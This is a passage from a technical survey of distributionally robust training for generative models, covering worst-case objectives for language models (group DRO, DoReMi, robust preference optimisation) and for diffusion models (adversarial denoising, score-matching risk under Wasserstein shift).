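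*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) applies worst-case training to neural posterior estimation, which trains a conditional flow on simulated data to infer a simulator's unknown parameters from an observation. These flows are often overconfident and put too much probability close to the training pairs, so the wider distribution that robust training produces is useful here. The method replaces the worst case over a W_2 ball of radius r with a tractable objective that bounds it up to an error of order r². The proof requires a smooth loss with limited growth, and the paper shows that two common kinds of flow, as it defines them, satisfy these conditions. To choose the radius, the method trains at several values and measures calibration on validation data, which can show when the distribution has become too wide.

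Another approach is to train a network to produce the worst case. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, learn a map that moves samples from a continuous reference distribution to a high-risk one, and test it on synthetic data and images. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) presents the same construction as a way to generate informative stress tests. For a flow's log-loss, such a map could replace running a PGD search on each example. But if the network is too limited to find the worst perturbations, it will underestimate the robust loss, as a weak attack does.

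*PeTeR* (2026) makes a trained model robust without access to its training data. It works on probabilistic circuits, which are structured so that they can calculate exactly many probabilities that other networks cannot. The method can represent the worst-case distribution explicitly and optimise against it, using a Wasserstein-type distance designed for circuits. The ball of distributions it considers is centred on the trained model instead of the data, so the radius has to cover the model's original errors as well as any later change in the data.

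## Worst-case training of language models

A language model computes log p_θ(x) exactly, as a flow does, but x is a sequence of tokens, and a token can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another token. To define a W∞ ball around a set of texts, we first have to choose how to measure the distance between two texts.

### Counting changed tokens

For texts of equal length, the simplest distance is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Texts of different lengths can count as infinitely far apart. The W∞ ball of radius k then contains every distribution reachable by replacing at most k tokens in each training text. Each text has finitely many neighbours within this distance, so one of them has the highest loss, and the W∞ theorem holds exactly. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is the highest log-loss that at most k substitutions can produce in each text,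 averaged over the training texts. The same argument works for edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions.

The model has to predict a substituted token as well as use it as context for later tokens. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in "The capital of France is Paris" takes one substitution, and robust training then raises the probability of the false sentence. The distance counts substitutions without considering meaning, so replacing "now" with "not" counts the same as replacing "big" with "large".

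Smoothing a model's predictions is enough to reduce this worst-case loss considerably. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and we mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every next-token prediction. The loss on any token is then at most log(50,000/0.01) ≈ 15.4, and smoothing raises it by at most about 0.01. But a model that samples from these smoothed predictions draws a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary about once every hundred tokens. Smoothing also doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong token on later predictions.

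No model can reduce the worst-case loss to zero. If N texts lie within k substitutions of x, at least one of them has a probability of 1/N or less, so the worst-case loss is at least log N. For a text of 1,000 tokens and k = 10, this lower bound is about 162, or 0.16 per token.

Finding the worst text is also hard. The same 1,000 tokens allow about 50 million single substitutions and 10¹⁵ pairs of substitutions. PGD does not apply directly, because it needs inputs that can change continuously.

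### Moving the embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and embeddings can change continuously. Write e(x_t) for the embedding of token x_t. Adversarial training on embeddings solves

min over θ: E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of −Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | e(x_1) + δ_1, …, e(x_{t−1}) + δ_{t−1}) ].

The perturbation changes the context embeddings but leaves the tokens to be predicted fixed, like the labels in image classification. With the fixed-label cost, the W∞ theorem applies to pairs of an embedding sequence and a token sequence. The worst-case distribution in this ball is generally not a distribution over texts, because most vectors are not the embedding of any token. If r is less than the smallest distance between two embeddings, the ball contains no altered text. A language model's mistakes during generation are whole wrong tokens, so a small embedding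 ball does not cover them. Any protection against exposure bias must therefore come from generalisation beyond the ball.

Keeping the targets fixed avoids the extra entropy that robust log-loss adds. If r is less than half the smallest distance between two embeddings, a sufficiently flexible network could map each perturbed vector back to the nearest token and then predict as usual. Its worst-case loss would equal its ordinary loss, so the robust optimum would still be P. In this setting, any conflict between ordinary and robust performance comes from the limits of the network or its training.

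The adversary in this objective knows the next token when it moves the context. Suppose the next token is heads or tails with equal probability, the context is a single number c = 0, and the model gives heads a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−c)). If the adversary can move c by at most r = 1, it can raise the expected loss from 0.69 to 1.31. An adversary that has to move c before the token is drawn can raise the loss only to 0.81. This second adversary is a better model of errors that are already in the context.

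The perturbation radius also has no meaning unless the scale of the embeddings is fixed. If a linear layer follows the embeddings, multiplying them by 10 and dividing that layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but perturbations of the same radius then have a tenth of the effect.

### The group DRO update

The best-known applications of DRO to language model training do not perturb texts or embeddings. They change how much each group of texts counts. The ambiguity set is the set of mixtures of named groups described earlier. Putting all the weight on the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, change the weights gradually. In its batch form, their algorithm works as follows:

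1. Give each of the m groups a weight q_g = 1/m.
2. Draw a batch with equal numbers from each group on average, and compute each group's mean loss L_g.
3. Multiply each q_g by e^{ηL_g}, where η is a step size, and divide by the total so that the weights again sum to 1.
4. Update θ by a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 3, and η = 0.1. After one update the weights are 47.5% and 52.5%, and after 50 updates with the same losses they are 0.7% and 99.3%. The ratio between the weights keeps growing as long as the second group's loss stays higher, whereas KL tilting at a fixed λ would give a fixed ratio for the same losses.

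The updates add less than 5% to the running time. For bounded, convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Log-loss has no upper bound and is not convex in a neural network's parameters, so the proof does not cover language models.

Fixed weights cannot always replace the changing ones. When the losses are convex, some fixed set of weights leads ordinary training to the robust solution, but such weights may not exist when the losses are not convex. In a counterexample with two training examples, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

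On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other, group DRO raised a classifier's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Sampling all groups equally gave only 64.8% on the worst group. The gain from group DRO depended on stopping training early. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence, the classifier fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, which left group DRO almost no loss to rebalance. Worst-group test accuracy was then 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. A language model is less exposed to this problem because text is partly unpredictable, unless it trains on a small data set enough times to memorise it.

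### Robustness to topics

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) begins with a case in which extra training data made a model worse at predicting reviews. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity (the exponential of the average log-loss per token) of 32 on new reviews. When the researchers added enough news sentences to make up 90% of the training data, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43, although the number of reviews in the training data stayed the same.

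Conditional value-at-risk over single sentences made the problem much worse. With α = 0.2, perplexity rose above 80, because the adversary could pick ungrammatical sentences unlike any realistic test set. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into 10 topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Their adversary reweighted whole topics, each by a factor of at most 1/α.

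At each step, the algorithm ranks the topics from highest to lowest average past loss and gives each in turn its maximum share until no probability is left. With α = 0.2, if the ranked topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, the first gets 50%, the second gets the other 50% and the third gets nothing. To keep training stable, Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2 and left each topic at least a tenth of its usual weight.

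On the mixture with 90% news, this method reduced perplexity compared with ordinary training by 5.5 points on Yelp reviews and by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the training data contained only reviews, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points. The models were small, and the target in the main test was the minority source, so the experiment shows what the method can do when a developer has correctly guessed the kind of shift.

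### Why a reference loss is needed

News had a higher entropy than reviews, so even a good model had a higher loss on news. An adversary that compared raw losses across topics therefore put almost all the weight on news. Oren and colleagues corrected this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's entropy from the loss.

Suppose a data set contains lists of random serial numbers, on which a model's loss is 5.0 per token and the unavoidable loss is 5, and recipes, on which its loss is 2.8 and the unavoidable loss is 2. Worst-case training on the raw losses would concentrate on the serial numbers, where the model cannot improve. Subtracting the unavoidable loss leaves 0 for the serial numbers and 0.8 for the recipes, so training concentrates on the recipes. This objective is the robust KL divergence described earlier.

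An error of the same size in every group's entropy estimate leaves the worst case unchanged, because the weights always sum to 1. Errors that differ between groups can change it. Oren and colleagues estimated entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before. Such a model should overstate entropy most for text with long-range structure, making that text look easier than it is.

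A stronger reference model reduces this error, but it may perform poorly on the same groups as the model being trained. If a reference model trained on little Swahili has a loss of 4.0 where 2.5 is achievable, a new model with a loss of 4.1 appears to have only 0.1 left to improve, when it could improve by 1.6.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the data for a larger model. The groups are domains, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages. The method has four steps:

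1. Train a small reference model in the usual way on a default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss that sets the domain weights is the amount by which the proxy's log-loss on each token exceeds the reference model's, or zero if it is lower.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole run.
4. Resample the data with the average weights, and train the large model on them with ordinary log-loss.

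Rounding negative differences up to zero keeps the loss non-negative, as the algorithm requires, but it biases the average upward. If the proxy's loss is lower by 1 on half the tokens in a domain and higher by 1 on the other half, the average difference is 0 but the rounded average is 0.5. A domain can therefore gain weight just because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if their average losses are equal.

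Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose a training data mixture for one with 8 billion, which took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. On The Pile, a collection of 22 domains, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the large model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including the 13 whose share had fallen. They suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between helps with the rest.

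The large model is not trained on a worst-case objective, so its success provides little evidence about DRO as a training objective. The relevant comparison is between the proxy and ordinary models of the same size. The table gives the average log-loss per token (log-perplexity) on The Pile.

| Training method | 280M, worst domain | 280M, average | 1B, worst domain | 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
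| Ordinary, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary, DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 1.83 |

At 1 billion parameters, group DRO gave a higher loss than ordinary training even on the worst domain. Xie and colleagues suspect that reweighting the loss works less well than resampling the data, particularly in larger models. The proxy in *TANDEM* (2026), a later method for choosing mixtures, also did worse than a model trained on equal shares of each domain. The averaged weights are a heuristic, since fixed weights may not reproduce a robust solution when the loss is not convex.

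### Later tests of DoReMi

The Pile's default weights were chosen by hand, so beating them is a fairly weak test of DoReMi. On a second data set, GLaM, the first round of DoReMi only matched the accuracy of a baseline that gave every domain an equal share. A second round, with a reference model trained on the mixture from the first, matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

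Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared DoReMi with equal shares on six combinations of domains, using models with 160 million parameters.

| Domains | Perplexity with equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| arXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
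| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi did worse on all three combinations that mix web text with code, though six combinations are too few to establish a pattern. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the weight update's assumption that training on one domain has no effect on the others. The perplexities are averages over domains, whereas group DRO tries to lower the worst excess loss, so these results test DoReMi more as a way to choose data than as a robust method.

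Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, tested larger models, with up to 4.1 billion parameters, on coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. They ran DoReMi with three reference mixtures. UniMax performed best of their nine baselines, both when data were plentiful and when they were scarce. It spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources, limits how often each one is repeated, and does not use any loss measurements. *TANDEM* also reports poor results for DoReMi with scarce data, and suggests that the reference model overfits the small domains and so gives a misleading baseline.

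The domain weights can be unstable. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi's weight for arXiv papers was 25% after 1,000 steps of proxy-model training and 6% after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also reports large oscillations.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *HERMES* (2026), which divides the data into 256 groups, DoReMi's weights gave lower average accuracy than equal weights in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. The paper draws no general conclusion from this. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that DoReMi did better than equal weights on small GPT-2 models, averaging 36.5% on nine benchmarks against 35.4%. Their own method, which groups texts by the gradients they produce rather than by source, reached 37.9%. A survey, *Data Mixing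 for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), notes that differences in models, domains and evaluation make such methods very hard to compare. DoReMi can improve on a poor mixture, but these results give little reason to expect it to beat simple rules reliably.

### When noise picks the worst group

A reference loss accounts for text that is unpredictable on average. Group DRO can still fail when the losses are not comparable or the estimates are noisy. The multiplicative update worsens both problems because it carries every past error forward into the group weights.

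*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) adapts group DRO to multilingual speech recognition, where the loss tends to grow with the length of a recording. Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognised best. With no good reference model available, CTC-DRO matches the total length of recordings across languages and changes the exponent in the weight update from ηL_g to ηL_g/(q_g + α), so that a group's weight grows more slowly when it is already large.

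With constant losses, the new update moves the weights toward values where q_g + α is proportional to L_g. For losses of 2 and 3 and α = 0.5, the weights settle at 30% and 70%, whereas group DRO would end at 0% and 100%. Across five sets of languages, the method reduced the error rate on the worst language by up to 47.1% and the average error rate by up to 32.9%. It limits the damage from losses that cannot be compared across groups, but it does not identify which group has the most room to improve.

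*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies noise in the estimates. A student model with 3 billion parameters learns from three teachers specialising in mathematics, code and following instructions. The student writes answers, and for each token the method computes the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token predictions. A scheduler sets how much training each subject gets.

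With plain group DRO, the subject with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and more than half the time its lead was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. A temporary jump in the code loss raised the weight of code from 30% to 56%, where it stayed after the jump had ended. Chen, Lin and colleagues made three changes:

- The scheduler keeps the shares closer to equal when the differences between subjects are small compared with the noise.
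- It clips each new loss to a range around the recent median, and recomputes the shares each time instead of multiplying the old ones.
- It defines the worst subject as the one whose loss has risen furthest above its own previous best, and then tilts the shares towards that subject within a KL ball.

The revised method came first on five of six benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 26.7%, compared with 23.9% for plain group DRO and 23.3% for a fixed mixture. Removing the tilt towards the worst subject left the mean score over the six benchmarks at 32.9%, while removing the adjustment for noise lowered it to 32.3%. These results suggest that most of the gain came from better estimates rather than the worst-case objective, though each variant was trained only once.

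### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Robust versions reweight these triples without changing the texts. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these versions on questions about European financial regulation. Group robust preference optimisation, by Ramesh and co-authors, minimises the highest DPO loss across groups of triples. Dr. DPO, by Wu and co-authors, is meant for data with mislabelled preferences. In the form that Rakhmasari and colleagues give, it minimises −β log E[e^{−ℓ/β}], where ℓ is the DPO loss and β > 0 is a constant. This reverses the signs in the KL worst case, so a triple whose loss is higher by β gets a weight lower by a factor of e. The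 method thus favours triples that the model already fits. This helps if the others are mislabelled, but it is closer to a best-case objective than a worst-case one. Rakhmasari and colleagues used three other language models to score each model's answers to 100 new questions, and checked the legal citations against the official answers. Ordinary DPO and the group-robust version tied for the best citation scores among the fine-tuned models, so the worst-case objective had no clear advantage on this measure.

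## Worst-case training of score-based models

A diffusion model trains on images mixed with random noise. An adversary could move the clean image x_0, either before or after the algorithm draws the noise, or it could move the noisy image x_t. Only moving x_0 before the noise is drawn is DRO over the data distribution.

### Moving the clean image

The training loss of one clean image is

ℓ_θ(x_0) = E_{t,ε}[ w_t · ‖ε_θ(a_t x_0 + σ_t ε, t) − ε‖² ],

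where w_t is the weight on noise level t. The average removes the random draws, and the noise has the same distribution whatever the data are. For fixed θ the loss is therefore an ordinary function of x_0, and the W∞ theorem applies exactly. DRO over a W∞ ball of radius r is the same problem as adversarial training in which each clean image moves by up to r.

The continuity condition is easy to meet. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the loss, so ℓ_θ is continuous even if the network has kinks or jumps, as long as its output doesn't grow too fast. On a bounded set of images, the second derivatives of ℓ_θ are also bounded. The objective that Sinha and colleagues' fixed-penalty method maximizes can therefore have a single peak even for a ReLU network, although the penalty needed rises as the lowest noise level falls.

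Training can run PGD on the clean image as usual, except that it draws fresh noise levels and noise at each ascent step and again for the final update of θ. The search then cannot fit the perturbed image x′ to a particular draw.

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) uses a similar search to stop diffusion models from imitating an artist's paintings. Its method, AdvDM, looks for a small change to a painting that raises the diffusion training loss over different draws of the noise. AdvDM attacks a fixed model, whereas robust training would repeat the search after every model update.

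### An adversary that sees the noise

It is simpler to draw one t and one ε and then search for the worst x′ for that draw. As in the earlier example with random noise, this gives a larger objective. Let L(x′, t, ε) be the weighted error for a single draw. For any permitted x′, L(x′, t, ε) is at most the highest error that any permitted point has for the same draw. Averaging over draws keeps this inequality, and the right side no longer depends on x′. Taking the highest value of the left side gives

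sup over x′ of E[L(x′, t, ε)] ≤ E[ sup over x′ of L(x′, t, ε) ].

The two sides are equal only if a single x′ is worst for almost every draw. An adversary that sees t but not ε gives a value between the two.

For one-dimensional data from N(0, 1) with a_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6, the best noise predictor is 0.6·x_t, and its error for a given x_0 is 0.48x_0 − 0.64ε. At x_0 = 0, the expected squared error is 0.41. An adversary that can move x_0 by up to 0.5 without seeing the noise can raise this to 0.47. One that sees the noise can always move x_0 in the direction that increases the magnitude of the error, which raises the loss to 0.71. The gap between the two adversaries is smaller where the loss averaged over the noise has a slope in x_0. At x_0 = 1, the adversary raises the loss by 0.29 without seeing the noise and by 0.37 when it sees it.

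Searching against the average of K fixed draws gives a loss between the two. At x_0 = 0 the loss is 0.467 + 0.245/√K, so increasing K from 1 to 16 lowers it from 0.71 to 0.53.

An adversary that sees the noise can also prevent the network from learning the score of any noised data distribution, because it makes the clean image x_0 depend on the noise ε. The noise is then no longer Gaussian given x_0, but the identity equating −E[ε | x_t]/σ_t with the score of the noised data relies on ε being independent of x_0.

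### Moving the noisy image

The adversary can instead add δ to x_t. We then have to decide which noise the network should predict at the new point, since

x_t + δ = a_t x_0 + σ_t(ε + δ/σ_t) = a_t(x_0 + δ/a_t) + σ_t ε.

If the clean image stays fixed, the noise has changed to ε + δ/σ_t. If the target stays ε, the clean image has effectively moved by δ/a_t. In the earlier example with x_0 = 1, ε = 0.5 and x_t = 1.1, moving x_t to 1.16 means that either the noise is now 0.6 or the clean value is now 1.075.

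In *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) add a perturbation δ to the input of each denoising step and use ε + δ/σ_t as the target. They contrast this with earlier work by Ning and co-authors, who add Gaussian noise δ to x_t but keep ε as the target. Because Ning's δ is random, the earlier method amounts to ordinary training on clean images with extra Gaussian noise.

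| What moves | What the adversary sees | Noise to predict | What the ambiguity set contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_0, by up to r | x_0 | ε | distributions of the data |
| x_0, by up to r | x_0, t and ε | ε | joint distributions of data and noise |
| x_t, by up to r | x_0, t and ε | ε | the same, with clean images moving by up to r/a_t |
| x_t, by up to r | x_0, t and ε | ε + δ/σ_t | joint distributions of clean and noisy images, with the clean images fixed |

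The W∞ theorem holds in every row because each loss is a fixed function of the variables in the last column. In the last row, the adversary changes only the noising process, so this objective doesn't directly protect against a change in the data.

The effect of a fixed radius also depends on the noise level. If the target stays ε, moving x_t by 0.06 at a_t = 0.01 corresponds to moving the clean image by 6. If the target is shifted instead, the same move at σ_t = 0.01 changes it by 6, which is six standard deviations of the noise.

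In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) compared two penalties on how the network's prediction responds to a change in its input. They scored the generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the images' feature statistics are from those of real images (lower is better). Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave an FID of 7.2. A penalty that kept the prediction constant, as adversarial training does for classifiers, gave 356.9, which means the images were useless. A penalty that made the prediction shift with the noise gave 28.68, and its images were smoother and had lost fine detail.

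The case of Gaussian data explains both results. If the data have variance s² in some direction, the best noise prediction rises with x_t at the rate σ_t/(a_t²s² + σ_t²), which is 0.6 for s = 1 in the example above. The first penalty pulls this rate towards 0, so the network treats every local change as part of the picture and leaves noise in its samples. The second pulls it towards 1/σ_t, or 1.67, so the network treats every local change as noise to remove. That is correct only in directions where the data don't vary. Images have many such directions, which may be why the second penalty did much less damage.

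### Robust denoising differs from robust score matching

The clean-image objective in the first row of the table is the exact DRO version of the denoising loss. The denoising loss matters only because minimising it gives the score, but in the robust problem, minimising the loss is no longer equivalent to learning the score.

Fix a noise level and a data distribution Q. Let q_t be the density of the noised data, s_θ = −ε_θ/σ_t the model's score, and d the number of dimensions. The error in the model's score splits into two parts:

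s_θ + ε/σ_t = (s_θ − ∇log q_t) + (∇log q_t + ε/σ_t).

Given x_t, the second part has mean zero, because ∇log q_t(x_t) = −E[ε | x_t]/σ_t. The expected squared length of the sum is then the sum of the two expected squared lengths. By the same identity, the second of these is d/σ_t² − J(q_t), where J(q_t) = E‖∇log q_t(x_t)‖² is the Fisher information of the noised data. So

E‖s_θ + ε/σ_t‖² = E‖s_θ − ∇log q_t‖² + d/σ_t² − J(q_t).

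The left side is the denoising loss in units of the score, or the noise-prediction error divided by σ_t². The first term on the right is the explicit score-matching loss, which cannot be computed from data because it contains the true score. Together, the remaining terms are the part of the noise that no network could predict. This part is never negative. It is zero when all the data are at a single point and approaches d/σ_t² when the data are very spread out.

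In ordinary training Q is always P, so the gap is a constant and both losses have the same minimiser. *Score-based generative models are provably robust* (Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis, 2024) omits the gap and writes the two losses as equal for noised training data. In the robust problem J(q_t) changes with the adversary's choice, so the adversary can raise the denoising loss just by spreading the data out. The explicit loss depends on Q through both the true score and the average, so the W∞ theorem doesn't apply to it.

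The gap plays the same role as entropy does for log-loss, and the two are directly related. Dividing x_t by a_t keeps the clean image at its original size and gives the noise variance v = σ_t²/a_t². By de Bruijn's identity, the entropy of the noised data rises with v at a rate equal to half its Fisher information. Adding up the gap over noise levels, with the weights that correspond to likelihood, gives the entropy of the least noisy version of Q, minus that of the noisiest version, plus a constant. The noisiest version is almost pure noise for every Q in the ball, so its entropy barely depends on Q, and the sum is essentially the entropy of Q after a little noise, up to a constant. The explicit loss sums to a KL divergence in the same way.

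With an unrestricted network, one noise level and a convex ambiguity set, the robust denoiser is the score of the distribution Q* whose noised version has the lowest Fisher information, just as robust log-loss leads to the distribution with the highest entropy. The lowest achievable denoising loss on Q is d/σ_t² − J(q_t), where J(q_t) is the Fisher information of the noised Q, so this loss is highest at Q*. The score of Q* cannot have a higher loss on another Q in the set than on Q*, because mixing a little of that Q into Q* would then raise the lowest achievable loss above its maximum.

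When the loss covers several noise levels, the worst-case Q depends on the weights w_t. In ordinary training, an unrestricted network has the same optimum for any positive weights, but in robust training the optimum depends on them. Suppose two-dimensional Gaussian data have standard deviations of 1 and 0, and the adversary can choose any distribution in a W_2 ball of radius 0.1 around the data. At a noise level where σ_t = a_t, the adversary gets the least informative distribution by using the whole radius to widen the direction with standard deviation 1. Where σ_t = 0.1a_t, it uses almost all of the radius to widen the other direction.

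The explicit loss matters partly because it controls sample quality. For data on a bounded domain with periodic edges, Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues bound the W_1 distance between the generated distribution and the data by a constant times the square root of the explicit loss, plus an error from starting the sampler at the wrong distribution. The constant grows with the square root of the steepest slope of the learned score. They don't use the unpredictable part of the denoising loss in this way, since it carries no information about the model.

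An adversary that maximised the explicit loss would have to estimate J(q_t), for example by training a second denoiser on the moved data and subtracting its loss. That loss plays the same role as the reference loss in language modelling, except that the second denoiser must be refitted whenever the adversary changes the data.

### The Gaussian case

Let P = N(0, 1) and give the model a linear score, s(x) = −kx. The denoising loss on Q is

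k²a_t²·E_Q[x_0²] + (1/σ_t − kσ_t)².

It depends on Q only through the second moment, whose largest value in a W_2 ball of radius r is M = (1 + r)². Minimising over k gives

k = 1/(a_t²M + σ_t²),

which is the score of N(0, (1 + r)²) after noising. The robust solution is therefore the score of the widest Gaussian in the ball. The same Gaussian is worst at every noise level, so the weights don't matter here and an adversary gains nothing by seeing t. Nor does the restriction to linear scores matter. Fisher information is at least the reciprocal of the variance, with equality for Gaussians, so no other distribution in the ball has less of it.

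Robust explicit score matching gives a different answer. If the ball is restricted to Gaussians with mean 0, their standard deviations lie between 1 − r and 1 + r. The best slope is then k = 1/√(v_1v_2), where v_1 and v_2 are the smallest and largest variances after noising. This slope lies between 1/v_2 and 1/v_1, the best slopes for the two extreme Gaussians. The table uses r = 0.1, a_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6.

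| Training objective | Slope k | Denoising loss on P | Worst denoising loss | Worst explicit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.778 | 1.912 | 0.0168 |
| Robust denoising | 0.882 | 1.792 | 1.896 | 0.0580 |
| Robust explicit | 1.002 | 1.778 | 1.913 | 0.0164 |

Robust denoising lowers the worst denoising loss by less than 1% but more than triples the worst explicit loss. It prepares the model for wider data, so the model performs badly when the data turn out narrower. Ordinary training, without an adversary, is almost optimal for the explicit loss.

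### When the worst case is finite

The worst-case loss over a W_p ball with finite p is finite only if the loss grows no faster than ‖x_0‖^p. The noise-prediction loss is a squared error, so for a W_2 ball the network's output can grow at most linearly with its input. Standard ReLU networks meet this condition, but networks that multiply activations together may not.

The worst-case loss over a W_1 ball is finite only if the denoiser's output grows no faster than the square root of ‖x‖. For bounded data, the best prediction is (x_t − a_t E[x_0 | x_t])/σ_t. The conditional mean is bounded, so an accurate denoiser's output grows linearly far from the data, which makes the worst case infinite. This problem does not arise with a W∞ ball and bounded images.

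Even a finite worst case can come almost entirely from the lowest noise levels. Suppose the network maps every point near an isolated training image back to that image. If the adversary moves the image by r = 0.1, the network's noise estimate wrongly includes the move and is off by about 0.1·a_t/σ_t. The squared error is about 100 at σ_t = 0.01 and 0.03 at σ_t = 0.5. The squared error in the score grows even faster as σ_t falls, as r²/σ_t⁴.

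### The likelihood bound survives

Diffusion training is related to likelihood through a bound on each example, and that bound carries over to the worst case. Let q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) be the distribution of the noisy versions of x_0. The model's probability of x_0 is the average, over these noisy versions, of p_θ(x_0, …, x_T)/q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0). By Jensen's inequality, the negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms, so

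−log p_θ(x_0) ≤ B(x_0) = E_q[ −log( p_θ(x_0, …, x_T)/q(x_1, …, x_T | x_0) ) ].

Wang and colleagues give the version averaged over the data. Yang Song and co-authors proved a continuous-time version for single examples in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021). Apart from terms that do not contain θ, B(x_0) is the noise-prediction loss with particular weights.

B depends only on x_0 and the inequality holds at every x_0, so the argument for variational autoencoders applies unchanged. Adversarial training on B minimises an upper bound on the robust log-loss. If the adversary's perturbation can also depend on the noise, the bound still holds but is looser.

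B contains a term for what remains of the image at the last noise level, ½a_T²‖x_0‖² plus a constant. Ordinary training drops this term because it does not depend on θ, but in the robust problem the adversary can change it. The term is small in practice, at most about 0.15 for 3,072 pixel values between −1 and 1 and a_T = 0.01. The weights matter more, because the worst case of the unweighted squared error bounds the log-loss only after it is multiplied by the largest weight, which can be very large at low noise.

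The bound on KL(P‖p_θ) that underlies Wen and Yang's ambiguity set is harder to extend to the worst case, because one of its terms contains the negative entropy of P. If Q replaces P, that term changes with Q. Robust denoising therefore bounds the worst-case log-loss but does not minimise a bound on the worst-case KL divergence.

### What a shift costs

Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, study the robust explicit loss directly. They ask how small it can be for any method that learns from n samples of P. Their diffusion has a_t = e^{−t/2} and σ_t² = 1 − e^{−t}, so σ_t² is close to t when t is small. The model learns the score only for times between t_0 > 0 and T, because the score can be infinite or undefined without noise. The shifted score risk of an estimated score ŝ is

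R_r(ŝ) = sup over W_2(Q, P) ≤ r of E[ (1/(T − t_0)) ∫ from t_0 to T of E‖ŝ(x_t, t) − ∇log q_t(x_t)‖² dt ],

where x_t is noised data from Q and the outer expectation is over the training sample. The shift changes both the points at which we test the score and the correct answer at those points.

For data in a bounded region and a fixed dimension d, Luo and colleagues construct an estimator whose risk is at most a constant times

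1/(n(T − t_0)t_0^{d/2}) + r²/(t_0(T − t_0)).

The first term is the error from learning P with a finite sample. The second is the cost of the shift, and more data does not reduce it. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose ŝ is, at every noise level, the score of a noised version of one clean distribution, and let p̂_t be the density of that version. By an identity of the de Bruijn type, the explicit loss integrated over time is then at most 2·KL(q_{t_0}‖p̂_{t_0}).
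2. This divergence is at most 2·KL(q_{t_0}‖p_{t_0}), where p_{t_0} is the density of noised P, plus a term that measures how well the model fits noised P. The second term does not involve Q.
3. After noising, a clean point x and its moved version y become Gaussians with the same variance, and the KL divergence between them is a_t²‖x − y‖²/(2σ_t²). Averaging over the best transport plan gives KL(q_{t_0}‖p_{t_0}) ≤ r²/(2(e^{t_0} − 1)), which is about r²/(2t_0).

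The third step explains why a Wasserstein ball works here, although KL divergence could be infinite for flows. Adding noise turns a small Wasserstein distance into a small KL divergence, but with less noise, the same distance can give a larger KL divergence. The low-noise calculation above gives the same rate, because summing r²/σ_t⁴ over times from t_0 onwards gives about r²/t_0.

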